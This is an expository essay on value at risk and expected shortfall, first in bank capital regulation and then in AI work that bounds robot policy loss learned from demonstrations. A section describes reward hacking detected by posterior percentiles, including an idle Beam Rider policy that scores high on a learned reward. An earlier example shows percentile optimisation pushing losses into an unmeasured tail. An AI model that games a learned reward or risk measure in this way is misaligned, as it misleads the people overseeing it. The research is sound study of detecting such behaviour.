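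There is little evidence on how well any of these defences worked. Exceptions were rare after 2009 in Begley and colleagues' sample, but they had been even rarer before the crisis, so calm markets may explain both. JPMorgan introduced another value-at-risk model in September 2012, which lowered the unit's figure by about 20%. Levin noted that regulators did not object at the time to any of the year's three model changes, though he had not investigated the reasons for the September change. Regulators later changed the risk measure to address losses hidden beyond the percentile, but banks still have an incentive to choose a favourable model.

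### A policy chosen by its percentile

The household robot's designers calculated its bound after the robot had learned its policy, so the policy wasn't chosen to lower the bound. Suppose they instead let a program search through many policies and choose the one with the lowest 95% value at risk across their 1,000 reward functions. The percentile ignores the size of the losses under the 30 functions in which the owner cares a great deal about the rug, so the search doesn't penalize a policy that makes those losses larger. If such a policy reduces the losses even slightly under the other 970 functions, the program will rank it higher.

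| Policy | Losses under the 1,000 reward functions | 95% value at risk | Average loss | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around the rug | 8 under all | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross the rug carefully (current policy) | 5 under 970, 100 under 30 | 5 | 7.85 | 62 |
| Cross the rug at speed | 4 under 970, 1,000 under 30 | 4 | 33.88 | 601.6 |
| Cross at speed and stack plates roughly | 3 under 950, 1,000 under 50 | 3 | 52.85 | 1,000 |

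The program chooses the last policy, which has the highest average loss and expected shortfall. The current policy does badly under only 3% of the reward functions, which leaves room to do badly under another 2%. The program uses that room on 20 functions in which the owner minds chipped plates. Basak and Shapiro's trader did the same by leaving outcomes with a total probability of exactly p uninsured. Neither case requires deception, and the reported percentile is correct in both.

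The robot's designers have a worse problem than the trader's employer, because the program minimises only the percentile and nothing limits how large the losses in the other 5% can become. The trader also cared about final wealth in a crash, so the worst losses grew by only a few percent. If the program minimised the average loss and used the percentile only as a limit, it would keep the current policy, because even the faster crossing raises the average from 7.85 to 33.88. If it minimised the expected shortfall, it would walk around the rug. Reporting the 99% value at risk as well would expose the two fast policies, but a program that minimised the 99% figure could still accept large losses on ten reward functions.

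## 2009 to 2026: regulators move to expected shortfall and argue over how to test it

Banks entered the financial crisis with value-at-risk figures based on several calm years. In July 2009 the Basel Committee responded by having them calculate the figure twice. The second version, stressed value at risk, applies to the bank's current positions the price movements from a continuous 12 months of severe losses, such as 2007 to 2008. It uses the same 99% level and ten-day period as the ordinary figure, and for a bank with steady figures and no penalties the new requirement was

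capital = 3 × value at risk + 3 × stressed value at risk

Suppose a bank's daily standard deviation is $1 million in a calm market and would be $3 million in a crisis. Its ten-day value at risk is $7.4 million on calm data and $22.1 million on stressed data. The old rule required $22 million of capital, and the new one $88 million. If a crisis arrives and ordinary value at risk rises to the stressed level, the new requirement rises by half, to $132 million. Capital is hardest to raise in a crisis, and under the old rule the requirement would have tripled.

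The bank still had to pick a bad year, and the worst year for its current portfolio might not have happened yet. Both figures were still percentiles, so neither measured the size of the losses beyond it.

### Choosing 97.5%

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. The paper came out in May, a week before JPMorgan disclosed the London Whale losses. A second consultation paper with the same title, published in October 2013, kept the proposal and based the calculation on a period of financial stress. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change that January. In January 2019, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* replaced the 2016 text with a corrected standard.

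Both standards set capital by expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The Committee chose this level to capture about as much risk as the 99% value at risk did. For a normal distribution the two almost coincide:

99% value at risk = 2.33 × σ

97.5% expected shortfall = 2.34 × σ

The measures differ when large losses are more common. With a tail index κ of 5, 97.5% expected shortfall exceeds 99% value at risk by 4%, and with a fatter tail, at κ = 3, by 11%. The gap is much wider for a bond with a 0.9% chance of defaulting and losing 100, whose value at risk is 0 but whose expected shortfall is 0.9 × 100/2.5 = 36. Switching to expected shortfall therefore has little effect on the capital required for an ordinary share portfolio, but a large effect for positions whose losses lie just beyond the 99th percentile.

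The new standards also replaced the ten-day period for all positions with periods of 10 to 120 days, depending on how long a bank would need to sell or hedge in a bad market. Stressed data raised a practical problem, because many of the prices in a bank's current model did not exist in 2008. The bank therefore calculates its stressed expected shortfall with only those prices that have a long enough history, and scales the result up:

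ES = ES(long-history prices, stress) × ES(all prices, now) / ES(long-history prices, now)

If the three figures on the right are 60, 25 and 20, the bank's expected shortfall is 75. The calculation assumes that the prices with a short history would add the same proportion of risk in a crisis as they do today.

The 2016 standard also put "constraints on the capital-reducing effects of hedging and diversification" (quoted in *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*). A bank calculates one expected shortfall for its whole portfolio and separate ones for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit, then averages the first figure with the sum of the others. If the whole-portfolio figure is 60 and the others add up to 100, the bank must use 80. Because expected shortfall is subadditive, the whole-portfolio figure cannot exceed the sum, so averaging can raise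 the figure the bank uses but never lower it.

### The missing score

While the Committee was consulting, statisticians were debating whether anyone could test an expected shortfall forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011), Gneiting asked which quantities are elicitable. A scoring rule compares a forecast with the outcome and assigns a penalty. A quantity is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which forecasting its true value always gives the lowest average penalty. The mean is elicitable, with squared error as the penalty, and so are percentiles. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 19 points for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and one point for each unit by which it falls short, so the best forecast is one that the loss exceeds one time in 20.

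Expected shortfall has no such rule, as two simple loss distributions show. Under distribution A, the loss is always 10. Under B, it is 12.5 with a probability of 4% and 0 otherwise. The 95% expected shortfall is 10 in both cases, since under B it is 4 × 12.5/5. If a fair coin decides which distribution produces the loss, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of 2% with a loss of 12.5 and 3% with a loss of 10, so the expected shortfall is 11. But a forecast's average penalty under the coin toss is halfway between its average penalties under A and B. A rule that gives 10 the lowest average penalty under both therefore also gives it the lowest under the coin toss, and a forecaster who correctly answers 11 does worse.

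Some practitioners concluded that expected shortfall could not be backtested, which, if true, would have been a serious objection to basing capital requirements on it. Acerbi and Székely rejected this conclusion in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2014), arguing that scoring rules are for ranking competing forecasts, whereas a supervisor wants to know whether one bank's model is acceptable. Supervisors had already tested value-at-risk models for almost two decades by counting exceptions, without using a scoring rule.

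Acerbi and Székely proposed three tests. In the simplest to apply, the bank divides each loss that exceeded its 97.5% value at risk by the expected shortfall it had forecast for that day, then adds up the results over a year of 250 trading days. An accurate model gives a total of 0.025 × 250 = 6.25 on average, because about six losses a year exceed the value at risk and their average size equals the expected shortfall. Acerbi and Székely calculated that an accurate model's total exceeds about 1.7 times this, or 10.6, in only 5% of years, and that this threshold hardly depends on how fat the tail is.

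A bank with eight such losses, each 1.5 times its expected shortfall, has a total of 12 and fails. Counting exceptions would not have revealed a problem, since an accurate model produces eight or more in nearly 30% of years. But the total depends on both the number of large losses and their size, so a failure does not show which of them the model got wrong. A bank can also pass with an expected shortfall that is too low if its value at risk is high enough to keep exceptions rare.

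Ranking turned out to be possible as well, provided that forecasters give both numbers. Fissler and Ziegel proved this in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2016). One of the scores their theorem allows, for a forecast v of the value at risk and s of the expected shortfall, is

score = (1/s) × [ v + max(L − v, 0)/p ] + ln s

where L is the loss that occurs and p is the share of worst cases, such as 0.025. The average of the expression in brackets is lowest when v is the true value at risk, and its lowest value is the true expected shortfall. Once v is right, the average score is therefore ES/s + ln s, which is lowest when s equals ES. The example with the coin does not contradict this, because A and B have the same expected shortfall but different values at risk, 10 and 0.

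With Gneiting, they suggested that supervisors use such scores to compare a bank's model with a standard one. Supervisors could then ask the bank to show that its model does better. In an ordinary backtest, a model passes unless the data are strong enough to reject it, which makes a difference when a year contains only six informative days.

A newer group of tests removes the fixed year. *E-backtesting*, which Wang, Wang and Ziegel first circulated in 2022, has the supervisor bet against the bank's forecasts with imaginary money. The supervisor starts with 1 and each day stakes a small fraction of the total on a ticket that pays

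max(L − v, 0) / ( p × (s − v) )

per unit staked. If the bank's value at risk is right and its expected shortfall is not too low, the ticket pays back at most the stake on average, so the supervisor cannot expect to profit. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. A supervisor can look every day and act as soon as the total passes 20.

Suppose a bank reports a 97.5% value at risk of 1.96 and an expected shortfall of 2.34, and the supervisor always stakes 1% of the total. An ordinary day reduces the total by 1%. A bank loss of 3 pays 110 times the stake and roughly doubles the total. Five such losses and 40 ordinary days bring the total from 1 to about 27, so the supervisor can reject the model after 45 days. The guarantee holds without assuming that losses are independent or follow a particular distribution. However, the test can be slow to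 detect a model that is only slightly wrong, and the delay depends on the size of the bets.

### Subadditivity and bad data

Another objection was that expected shortfall is sensitive to errors in the data. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, studied how much a risk estimate changes when a few observations change. Suppose a bank uses 1,000 past days, so that its 97.5% expected shortfall is the average of the worst 25 losses. If someone enters one of those losses as 1,000 instead of 10, the expected shortfall rises by 990/25, or about 40, while the value at risk does not change.

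They proved that this conflict applies to any measure that averages percentiles of historical losses. Such a measure cannot be both subadditive and robust. Robust here means that a small contamination of the data has only a small effect. Subadditivity requires giving the worst outcomes at least as much weight as milder ones, so a single extreme entry can dominate the result. As a compromise, they suggested averaging the percentiles only up to some level below 100%, which restores robustness but gives up subadditivity.

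Whether this counts against expected shortfall depends on what the extreme entry is. The bank should ignore a typing error, but a measure that ignores the only crash in the data has the defect regulators were trying to remove. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2014) argued that the all-or-nothing definition of robustness does not suit risk measurement, and proposed measuring robustness by degree. Under their definition, expected shortfall is less robust than value at risk but does not fail outright. Banks can also catch typing errors by checking their data, but they cannot learn from such checks whether the one crash in their sample makes crashes look more or less likely than they are.

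### What supervisors test instead

Regulators did not adopt any of the new tests for setting capital. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, supervisors still use the three-zone backtest of 1996, which counts exceptions to a one-day 99% value at risk. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2 instead of from 3 to 4. The penalties are proportionally unchanged, so they still do little more than cancel the benefit of underreporting risk.

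Supervisors thus test a one-day percentile on recent data, while capital is set by a tail average over 10 to 120 days on data from a crisis. If a bank's model gets the 99th percentile right but understates the losses beyond it by half, the bank will still have the expected two or three exceptions a year, so supervisors who count exceptions will not see that its capital is too low.

One change to the backtest deals with contaminated profits. Banks must now count exceptions against both the actual result and the hypothetical result of leaving positions unchanged, and use the higher number. Under this rule, La Caixa would have counted eight exceptions for 2007 and nine for 2008.

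Supervisors also approve models desk by desk. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in a year. Both limits are lenient, at 4.8 times the number of exceptions expected from an accurate model.

#### The profit-attribution test

Banks' risk models often use simpler formulas and fewer prices than the systems that value the trades. The profit-attribution test checks whether these simplifications matter. For each of the past 250 days, a trading desk calculates the profit or loss from that day's price movements twice, once with its risk model and once with its own pricing system, leaving positions unchanged. The desk passes if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.8 and their distributions are similar enough. If the correlation is below 0.7, the desk must use the regulators' standard formula.

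Well-hedged desks have trouble with this test. Suppose the risk model's daily result differs from the pricing system's by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the desk's profits have a standard deviation of 10, the rank correlation is above 0.99. If the desk hedges until its profits have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation drops to 0.69 and the desk fails, even though the model's error is unchanged and the desk is safer. This is consistent with the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which describes desks failing for reasons not necessarily connected with deficient models.

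#### Charges for missing data and the floor

A bank may put a price or rate into its expected shortfall model only if it can show enough real transactions. The 2019 standard requires 100 in a year, or 24 with at least four in every 90-day period. A price or rate that fails this test, such as the credit spread of a company whose bonds rarely trade, gets a separate capital charge based on a stress scenario, which the bank adds to its total with little allowance for diversification. Banks must therefore hold capital against missing data, whereas under the old rules a price that never moved because nobody traded looked safe. The charge can be large, and banks told the Commission that it was a key obstacle to developing internal models.

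Regulators set the weights in the standard formula, which applies to desks that fail their tests and limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own model. Once the rules are fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. A model that would halve the total could therefore reduce it by only 27.5%. The floor also limits the reward for gaming, since a bank gains nothing by pushing its figure below it.

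### December 2026

Value at risk still sets trading capital for banks with internal models in the US, the EU and the UK, ten years after the Basel Committee adopted its replacement. Canada and Japan have put the new standards into effect.

In the US, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued a joint proposal on 19 March 2026 (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026) that would replace value at risk with a measure based on expected shortfall (Orrick, 2026). The US version is softer than the Basel text in places. It includes a three-year transition for the profit-attribution test (Jones Day, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, 2026), and the agencies rejected the floor for market risk (Mondaq, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected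 a vote on the final rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

The EU postponed the new rules twice and has scheduled them for 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* explains the amendments it adopted in June 2026, which would soften the rules for three years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Until the end of 2029, the profit-attribution test would be used only for monitoring. A bank could include a risk in its model with only two real prices a year, but it would have to assume that it needs longer to sell. With ten prices, for example, it would assume 250/10 = 25 days, rounded up to 40. If the new rules would raise a bank's requirement, the bank could multiply it by a factor that brings it back to the level of the 2009 rules. For such a bank with an internal model, value at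 risk would still determine the requirement in practice.

The European Commission expects the UK to apply the new standard formula from 2027 and the internal-model rules from 2028. In April, Devasabai (2026) reported in *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* that the UK was reviewing the American and European proposals before settling its internal-model rules. FRTB, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, is the usual name for the new standards.

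Few banks seem to want internal models under these conditions. The Commission describes their adoption worldwide as "very limited". Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that UBS and the Bank of Montreal, which are already subject to the new standards, both chose the standard formula. In October, Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the EU's concessions had done little to persuade banks in Europe to use internal models. A month later, Wilkes (2026) found in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expected further reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly, on a limited number of desks.

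The safeguards have reduced the opportunities for gaming and the capital savings that drew banks to internal models in the 1990s, and many banks now prefer a standard formula they cannot influence. It is hard to say how much of this is a loss. A bank that uses the standard formula for capital can still run a good model for its own decisions, but it has less reason to pay for one, and supervisors see less of the model.

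### A tail average of policy loss

Expected shortfall would give the household robot's designers a bound that responds to the size of the worst losses. Their 95% value at risk is 5 and their 95% expected shortfall is 62. If one of the 30 bad reward functions gave a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, perhaps because the rug is an heirloom, the value at risk would stay at 5 and the expected shortfall would rise to (10,000 + 29 × 100 + 20 × 5)/50 = 260.

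That one function accounts for most of the new figure, so the designers have to know whether to believe it. It may be the warning they were looking for, or it may come from a prior that allows absurdly large rewards. Limiting the scale of the reward, as Brown and Niekum did, also limits the loss, but the expected shortfall then depends on the limit the designers choose. They may also never draw the function. If its probability is one in 1,000, 1,000 draws from the posterior will miss it 37% of the time, and the expected shortfall will then be about 62. More draws make a miss less likely but take more computing time.

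Expected shortfall is harder to test than a percentile. To check a percentile, the designers need to know only whether each home's loss exceeded the bound, but for expected shortfall they also need to know by how much, in units that mean the same in every home. They also need more homes. A test in 299 homes, enough to support a 99% bound, has a 74% chance of including no home with the heirloom rug. The designers would need 2,995 homes for a 95% chance of including at least one, and they could learn little from one case about the typical size of such losses.

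The methods from finance carry over more easily to simulation, where the designers choose the owners' reward functions and can calculate every loss. They could use Fissler and Ziegel's score to compare two models of how people demonstrate what they want, with each model producing a value at risk and an expected shortfall for the same simulated homes. They could also bet against their own bounds one home at a time and stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough, without fixing the number of homes in advance.

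Designers may be more honest if they add a separate charge for things the demonstrations never touched, rather than including them in a tail average. If no demonstration went near the rug, the 3% probability that the owner cares a great deal about it comes entirely from the prior. The designers could leave the rug out of the posterior, which gives a loss of 5, and add the full 95 that the robot would lose in the bad case. The resulting bound of 100 exceeds the expected shortfall of 62, and a few demonstrations near the rug could lower it.

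## 2004 to 2024: AI researchers bound policy loss with value at risk

Early guarantees for systems that learn from demonstrations covered every possible reward function, without using percentiles or the functions' probabilities. Because they covered even reward functions that the demonstrations made implausible, they could require thousands of demonstrations for a task that a person would expect to show a few times.

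### Guarantees for any reward function

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a program to learn tasks such as highway driving, where even a good driver would struggle to write down how much a safe following distance is worth compared with speed. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the situation, such as being in the middle lane or having just hit another car. Nobody knows the weights w, but their absolute values add up to at most one. A policy's expected total reward is then

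V(π, R) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π)

where μ₁(π) is the discounted total of the first feature that the policy produces on average, and so on. Two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A robot that uses each lane, tailgates and collides as often as the expert does therefore performs as well as the expert, even if its designers never find out what the expert cared about.

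Their algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below a tolerance ε. A system that picks a policy at random from the list, with suitable probabilities, comes within ε of the expert's performance under any weights.

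The designers still have to estimate the expert's feature totals from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved that the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With eight features, a discount factor γ of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 9,200 demonstrations, and halving the tolerance quadruples that number.

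In 2008, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that this guarantee works in both directions. A system that matches the expert's feature totals does almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly. They described the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. If the designers know which features are good and which are bad, the resulting policy can outperform the expert, for example by producing more of every good feature. Ignoring smaller sources of error, their guarantee needs

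m ≥ 18 / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With 100 features and the other settings unchanged, this reduces the number of demonstrations required from about 166,000 to about 15,000. With fewer than nine features, the older formula gives a lower number.

Both formulas rely on Hoeffding-style inequalities, which limit how far an average can be from its true value. These inequalities are cautious because they hold whatever the distribution of the data, as does Chebyshev's inequality, which Stahl used to defend the banks' multiplier of three. The formulas also use little of the information in a demonstration. A driver who changes lanes to avoid a slow car shows that a lane change is better than a collision, but the feature totals include only the lane change. The formulas compare a policy with the expert's, so they bound policy loss only if the expert behaves optimally.

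### Brown and Niekum's method

Brown and Niekum considered only reward functions that are plausible given the demonstrations. They started from the model of a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often, which gives the demonstrations D the likelihood

P(D | R) = product over all demonstrated (s, a) of exp(c × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c × Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available in state s, so the likelihood depends on what the demonstrator could have done but didn't. If a reward function makes the lane change much better than staying behind the slow car, it gives the driver's choice a high probability. Under the prior, all sets of weights whose absolute values add up to one are equally plausible.

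The program draws reward functions from the posterior by taking a random walk through the possible weights, a technique known as Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step it proposes a small change to the weights, works out the best behaviour under the new reward function and computes the likelihood of the demonstrations. If the likelihood rises, it accepts the change. If the likelihood falls to, say, 30% of its previous value, it accepts the change with a probability of 30%. Over a long walk, the time the program spends near any set of weights is proportional to their posterior probability. In the grid-world experiments, the walk had 10,000 steps. Brown and Niekum discarded the first 100 and then kept every twentieth, because neighbouring steps are too similar to count as separate draws. This left about 495 reward functions.

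For each of these, the program subtracts the expected total reward of the policy under evaluation from that of the best policy. It then sorts the N losses from smallest to largest. The obvious estimate of the 95% value at risk is the loss 95% of the way up the list, but another set of draws would give a slightly different number. The program therefore reports a loss a little further up, at position

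k = ⌈ Nα + z × √( Nα(1 − α) ) − ½ ⌉

where α is the level of the value at risk, z is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and the brackets mean rounding up. (Here k is a position in the list, not the number of features.) The formula comes from the binomial distribution. Each draw has a probability α of falling below the true percentile, so with 1,000 draws and α at 95%, the number that do so averages 950 and has a standard deviation of 6.9. There is about a 95% chance that it will be no more than 961. The formula accordingly gives position 961:

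k = ⌈ 950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5 ⌉ = 961

The household robot's loss was 5 under 970 reward functions and 100 under the other 30, so the 961st-smallest loss is still 5. If 40 of the 1,000 reward functions had produced a loss of 100, the 950th loss would be 5 and the 961st would be 100. The second confidence level protects against drawing too few high-loss reward functions by chance. With 100,000 draws, the program would report the 95,113th loss, barely above the 95% mark, because chance matters less in a larger sample.

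Taking more draws does not reduce errors in the model of the demonstrator, the choice of features or the prior, because these errors affect every draw alike. The confidence level in a bound described as "95% value at risk with 95% confidence" therefore accounts only for sampling error.

The method has three advantages over the older guarantees. It works for any policy, including one that an engineer tuned by hand. It can use fragments of demonstrations. And it compares the policy with the best one available instead of with the demonstrator, who may make mistakes. Its disadvantage is computing time, because the program must solve a planning problem at every step of the walk.

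### Grid worlds and a highway

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random grid worlds, each nine squares by nine. Every square had one of eight types of terrain, and a move went in the intended direction 70% of the time. The researchers chose a random true reward function for each world so they could calculate the true policy loss and compare it with the bound.

To compare directly with Syed and Schapire's guarantee, they rearranged its formula to bound the loss for a fixed number of demonstrations. They took the robot's policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, to which this guarantee also applies.

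| Demonstrations | 95% value-at-risk bound | 99% value-at-risk bound | Older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.8 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.5 |

The 95% bound held in 98% of cases and the 99% bound in all of them. The older bound also always held, but it was larger than any loss possible in these worlds. The rewards of two squares differ by at most 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 no policy can lose more than 10. Based on the figures in the table, the older bound drops below 10 only after about 200 demonstrations, and it takes 23,146 to reach the 0.94 that the new method gives after one. The formula in the paper's appendix gives somewhat lower values for the older bound (101.9, 45.6 and 34.0), but these also exceed 10.

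The researchers also tested the bounds on bad policies, because a bound that holds only for good ones is of little use. They took the best policy for each world and replaced its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 squares. After nine demonstrations, the value-at-risk bounds held more than 95% of the time. After one demonstration, they held less often as the policies got worse, except at the 99% level. All these demonstrations came from a flawless simulated expert, but when the expert made mistakes, how often the bounds held depended on the choice of c.

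In the second task, a simulated highway, the robot's car moved faster than the traffic and had to change lanes to avoid other cars. The researchers gave the program one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. The program then evaluated three policies.

| Policy | Average number of collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% value-at-risk bound |
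|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right-hand lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stay on the road, ignore other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stay on the road, try to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The value-at-risk bound ranked the policies in order of collisions, while the worst-case bound ranked the careful policy last. The task had no true reward function, so the experiment tested the ranking but not whether the bounds held.

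Brown and Niekum also tried using the percentile to improve a policy. In a small grid, one demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much. The most likely reward function made red only slightly worse, and the best policy under it crossed red squares. The program then repeatedly changed the action in one square, choosing the change that most reduced the 99% value at risk, until no change helped. The final policy avoided the red squares. Minimizing a percentile can increase the losses beyond it, as the household example showed. That danger was small here because the main uncertainty was how bad red was, and avoiding red also reduces the loss under all the more extreme reward functions.

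### Why they chose the percentile

AI researchers took up value at risk just after banking regulators had decided to replace it. The Basel Committee adopted expected shortfall in its place in January 2016, and Brown and Niekum circulated their paper in 2017 and published it in 2018.

The researchers chose value at risk because it was well known and widely used, easy to compute from sampled reward functions, and the probabilistic counterpart of the worst-case bound. They noted that expected shortfall or another risk measure could replace it. None of their reasons addresses the main complaint about value at risk in banking, that it ignores the size of the losses beyond the percentile. Ease of computation is also a weak reason, since averaging the worst 5% of the sorted losses takes no more work than picking one of them.

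Other complaints about value at risk in banking mattered less in a research paper. No capital requirement depended on the bound, so nobody gained by making it too low. Researchers can also easily check a percentile in a simulation by counting the worlds in which the loss exceeds it.

### Asking for help where the risk is highest

If a bound is too high, the robot needs more demonstrations, and some would help more than others. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) has the robot compute the value at risk separately for each possible starting state. The robot asks a person what to do in the state with the highest value at risk, updates the posterior and repeats until every state's value at risk is below a chosen threshold. Alternatively, the robot can act out its policy from the riskiest state and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts, which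 is often easier than giving a demonstration.

Earlier methods had the robot ask about states where it was least certain which action was best. This can waste a question, as one of the paper's examples shows. Blue squares of unknown value lie along the right-hand side of a grid, and the robot has to cross one from any starting square there, so the answer to a second question about this area would make little difference. The older method has the robot ask that question anyway. The risk-based method has it ask about a state next to a yellow square, which the robot can avoid if yellow turns out to be bad.

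In random grids with 48 features, the risk-based questions reduced policy loss faster than random questions or the older method. A rival method for choosing which behaviour to show for criticism yielded more information per question, but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-based method. The risk-based questions had only a small advantage over random ones where almost any question was informative. In a grid with few informative states, bringing the worst loss below 0.01 took 3.45 times as many demonstrations with random questions as with risk-based ones.

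The researchers also taught a robot to set a table. One demonstration of placing a vase might mean that the vase belongs in the centre, that it can stand anywhere, or that it should go near a particular cup. The robot generated 50 possible rearrangements of the other objects and asked about the one with the highest 95% value at risk. The loss in this task was the distance between where the robot would put the vase and where the person wanted it, which made the bound easy to interpret. On average over 100 trials with simulated demonstrations, the bound stayed above the robot's largest actual error and tightened with more demonstrations.

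The choice of percentile affects which questions the robot asks. Suppose the posterior gives a 3% probability to a disaster in one state and no loss otherwise. The 95% value at risk there is zero, so the robot would first ask about states with small but likely losses, and might stop before asking about the disaster. Choosing questions by expected shortfall would avoid this.

### From demonstrations to preferences

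Solving a planning problem for each candidate reward function takes a fraction of a second in a small grid. For an Atari video game, it means training a game-playing program from scratch. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, put the time at more than ten hours per reward function on a powerful graphics processor. Their method, Bayesian REX, avoids this by learning from preferences. Given two recorded games, i and j, a person says which is better, and the model assumes that

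P(j preferred to i) = exp(βR(j)) / ( exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)) )

where R(i) is the total reward of game i under a candidate reward function and β is how reliable the person's judgements are. To compute this, the program only has to add up rewards along games that already exist. It does not need to know the best way to play.

The reward also has to be quick to compute. Before sampling begins, a neural network learns to summarise each screen in 64 numbers by training on tasks such as predicting the next screen or identifying the action that led from one screen to another. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and only the weights vary between draws, so the program can total each of the 64 numbers over a game once and reuse the totals for every candidate reward function. With 12 recorded games, which give 66 pairs to compare, a laptop drew 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes.

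Brown and colleagues used this to calculate a lower bound on a policy's return, the 5th percentile of its expected total reward across the draws. This differs from a bound on policy loss. Computing the loss would require finding the best policy for each of the 100,000 reward functions, which would bring back the computation they had just removed.

In all five games the researchers tried, a program trained on the average of the sampled reward functions scored higher than the best of the 12 recorded games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, it averaged 391 points, while the best recorded game scored 32.

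#### Detecting reward hacking

A policy hacks its reward when it scores well on the learned reward function without doing what people wanted. The researchers suspected that their reward functions might allow this. The better games in the recordings tended to be longer, so a learned reward function could give a few points for merely staying alive. To test this in the shooting game Beam Rider, they wrote a policy that does nothing. It kept the game running until the emulator timed out after almost 100,000 steps.

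| Policy in Beam Rider | Average predicted return | 5th percentile of return | Actual game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly trained | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Trained the longest | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

The idle policy looks like the best of the three on average over the posterior. The percentile reveals its risk, because some plausible reward functions subtract a little at every step and the idle policy takes an enormous number of steps.

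The results from Breakout are less encouraging. A policy that never released the ball, and so scored nothing, had a 5th percentile of 1.0, slightly above the 0.5 of a weak policy that did score points. A policy that scored 401 had a 5th percentile of −370.2. It had knocked out bricks in the upper layers, which nobody had reached in the recorded games, so the preferences did not rule out that hitting those bricks was bad. The low percentile was a sign of unfamiliar behaviour, which was hacking in Beam Rider but excellent play in Breakout.

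A person could settle this quickly by ranking games played by the two policies. The researchers added one game by each policy to the collection and ranked the two games best and worst. The excellent policy's 5th percentile rose to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. A low percentile may therefore be more useful as a reason to examine a policy than as a reason to reject it.

Bayesian REX also ranked recordings of human play correctly. In one Beam Rider recording, the player moved and fired convincingly while trying not to hit anything. Its 5th percentile was 2.4, lower than the 4.5 for a player who tried but played badly. The learned reward and the game score have different units, so these comparisons show whether the bounds rank policies correctly but not how often the bounds hold. Brown and colleagues caution that the bounds are safe only if the 64 numbers capture what matters, the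 random walk explores the posterior properly and the preferences are accurate.

### Optimising expected shortfall instead

Reward hacking is a reason to take risk into account during training instead of checking for it afterwards. In 2020, Brown and colleagues developed a method for this that uses expected shortfall instead of value at risk. They avoided value at risk partly because it ignores the tail and is not coherent, two objections familiar from finance. They also avoided it because finding the policy with the best value at risk under an uncertain reward function is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem.

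The difficulty comes from deciding which cases to ignore. With 1,000 reward functions and a 95% level, the program has to find the best set of 50 to sacrifice, and there are more than 10⁸⁴ such sets. Expected shortfall requires no such choice. In terms of losses L, it equals the lowest value, over all numbers v, of

v + (average of max(L − v, 0)) / (1 − α)

which is the expression inside Fissler and Ziegel's score. The program can adjust v and the policy at the same time, and this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently even with thousands of variables. The variables are v and how often the policy takes each action in each state. Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

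Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), combines the tail with the average:

maximise λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst 5% of cases)

The user chooses λ between 0 and 1. The program ignores risk at 1 and considers only the tail at 0. A setting of 0 may produce a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

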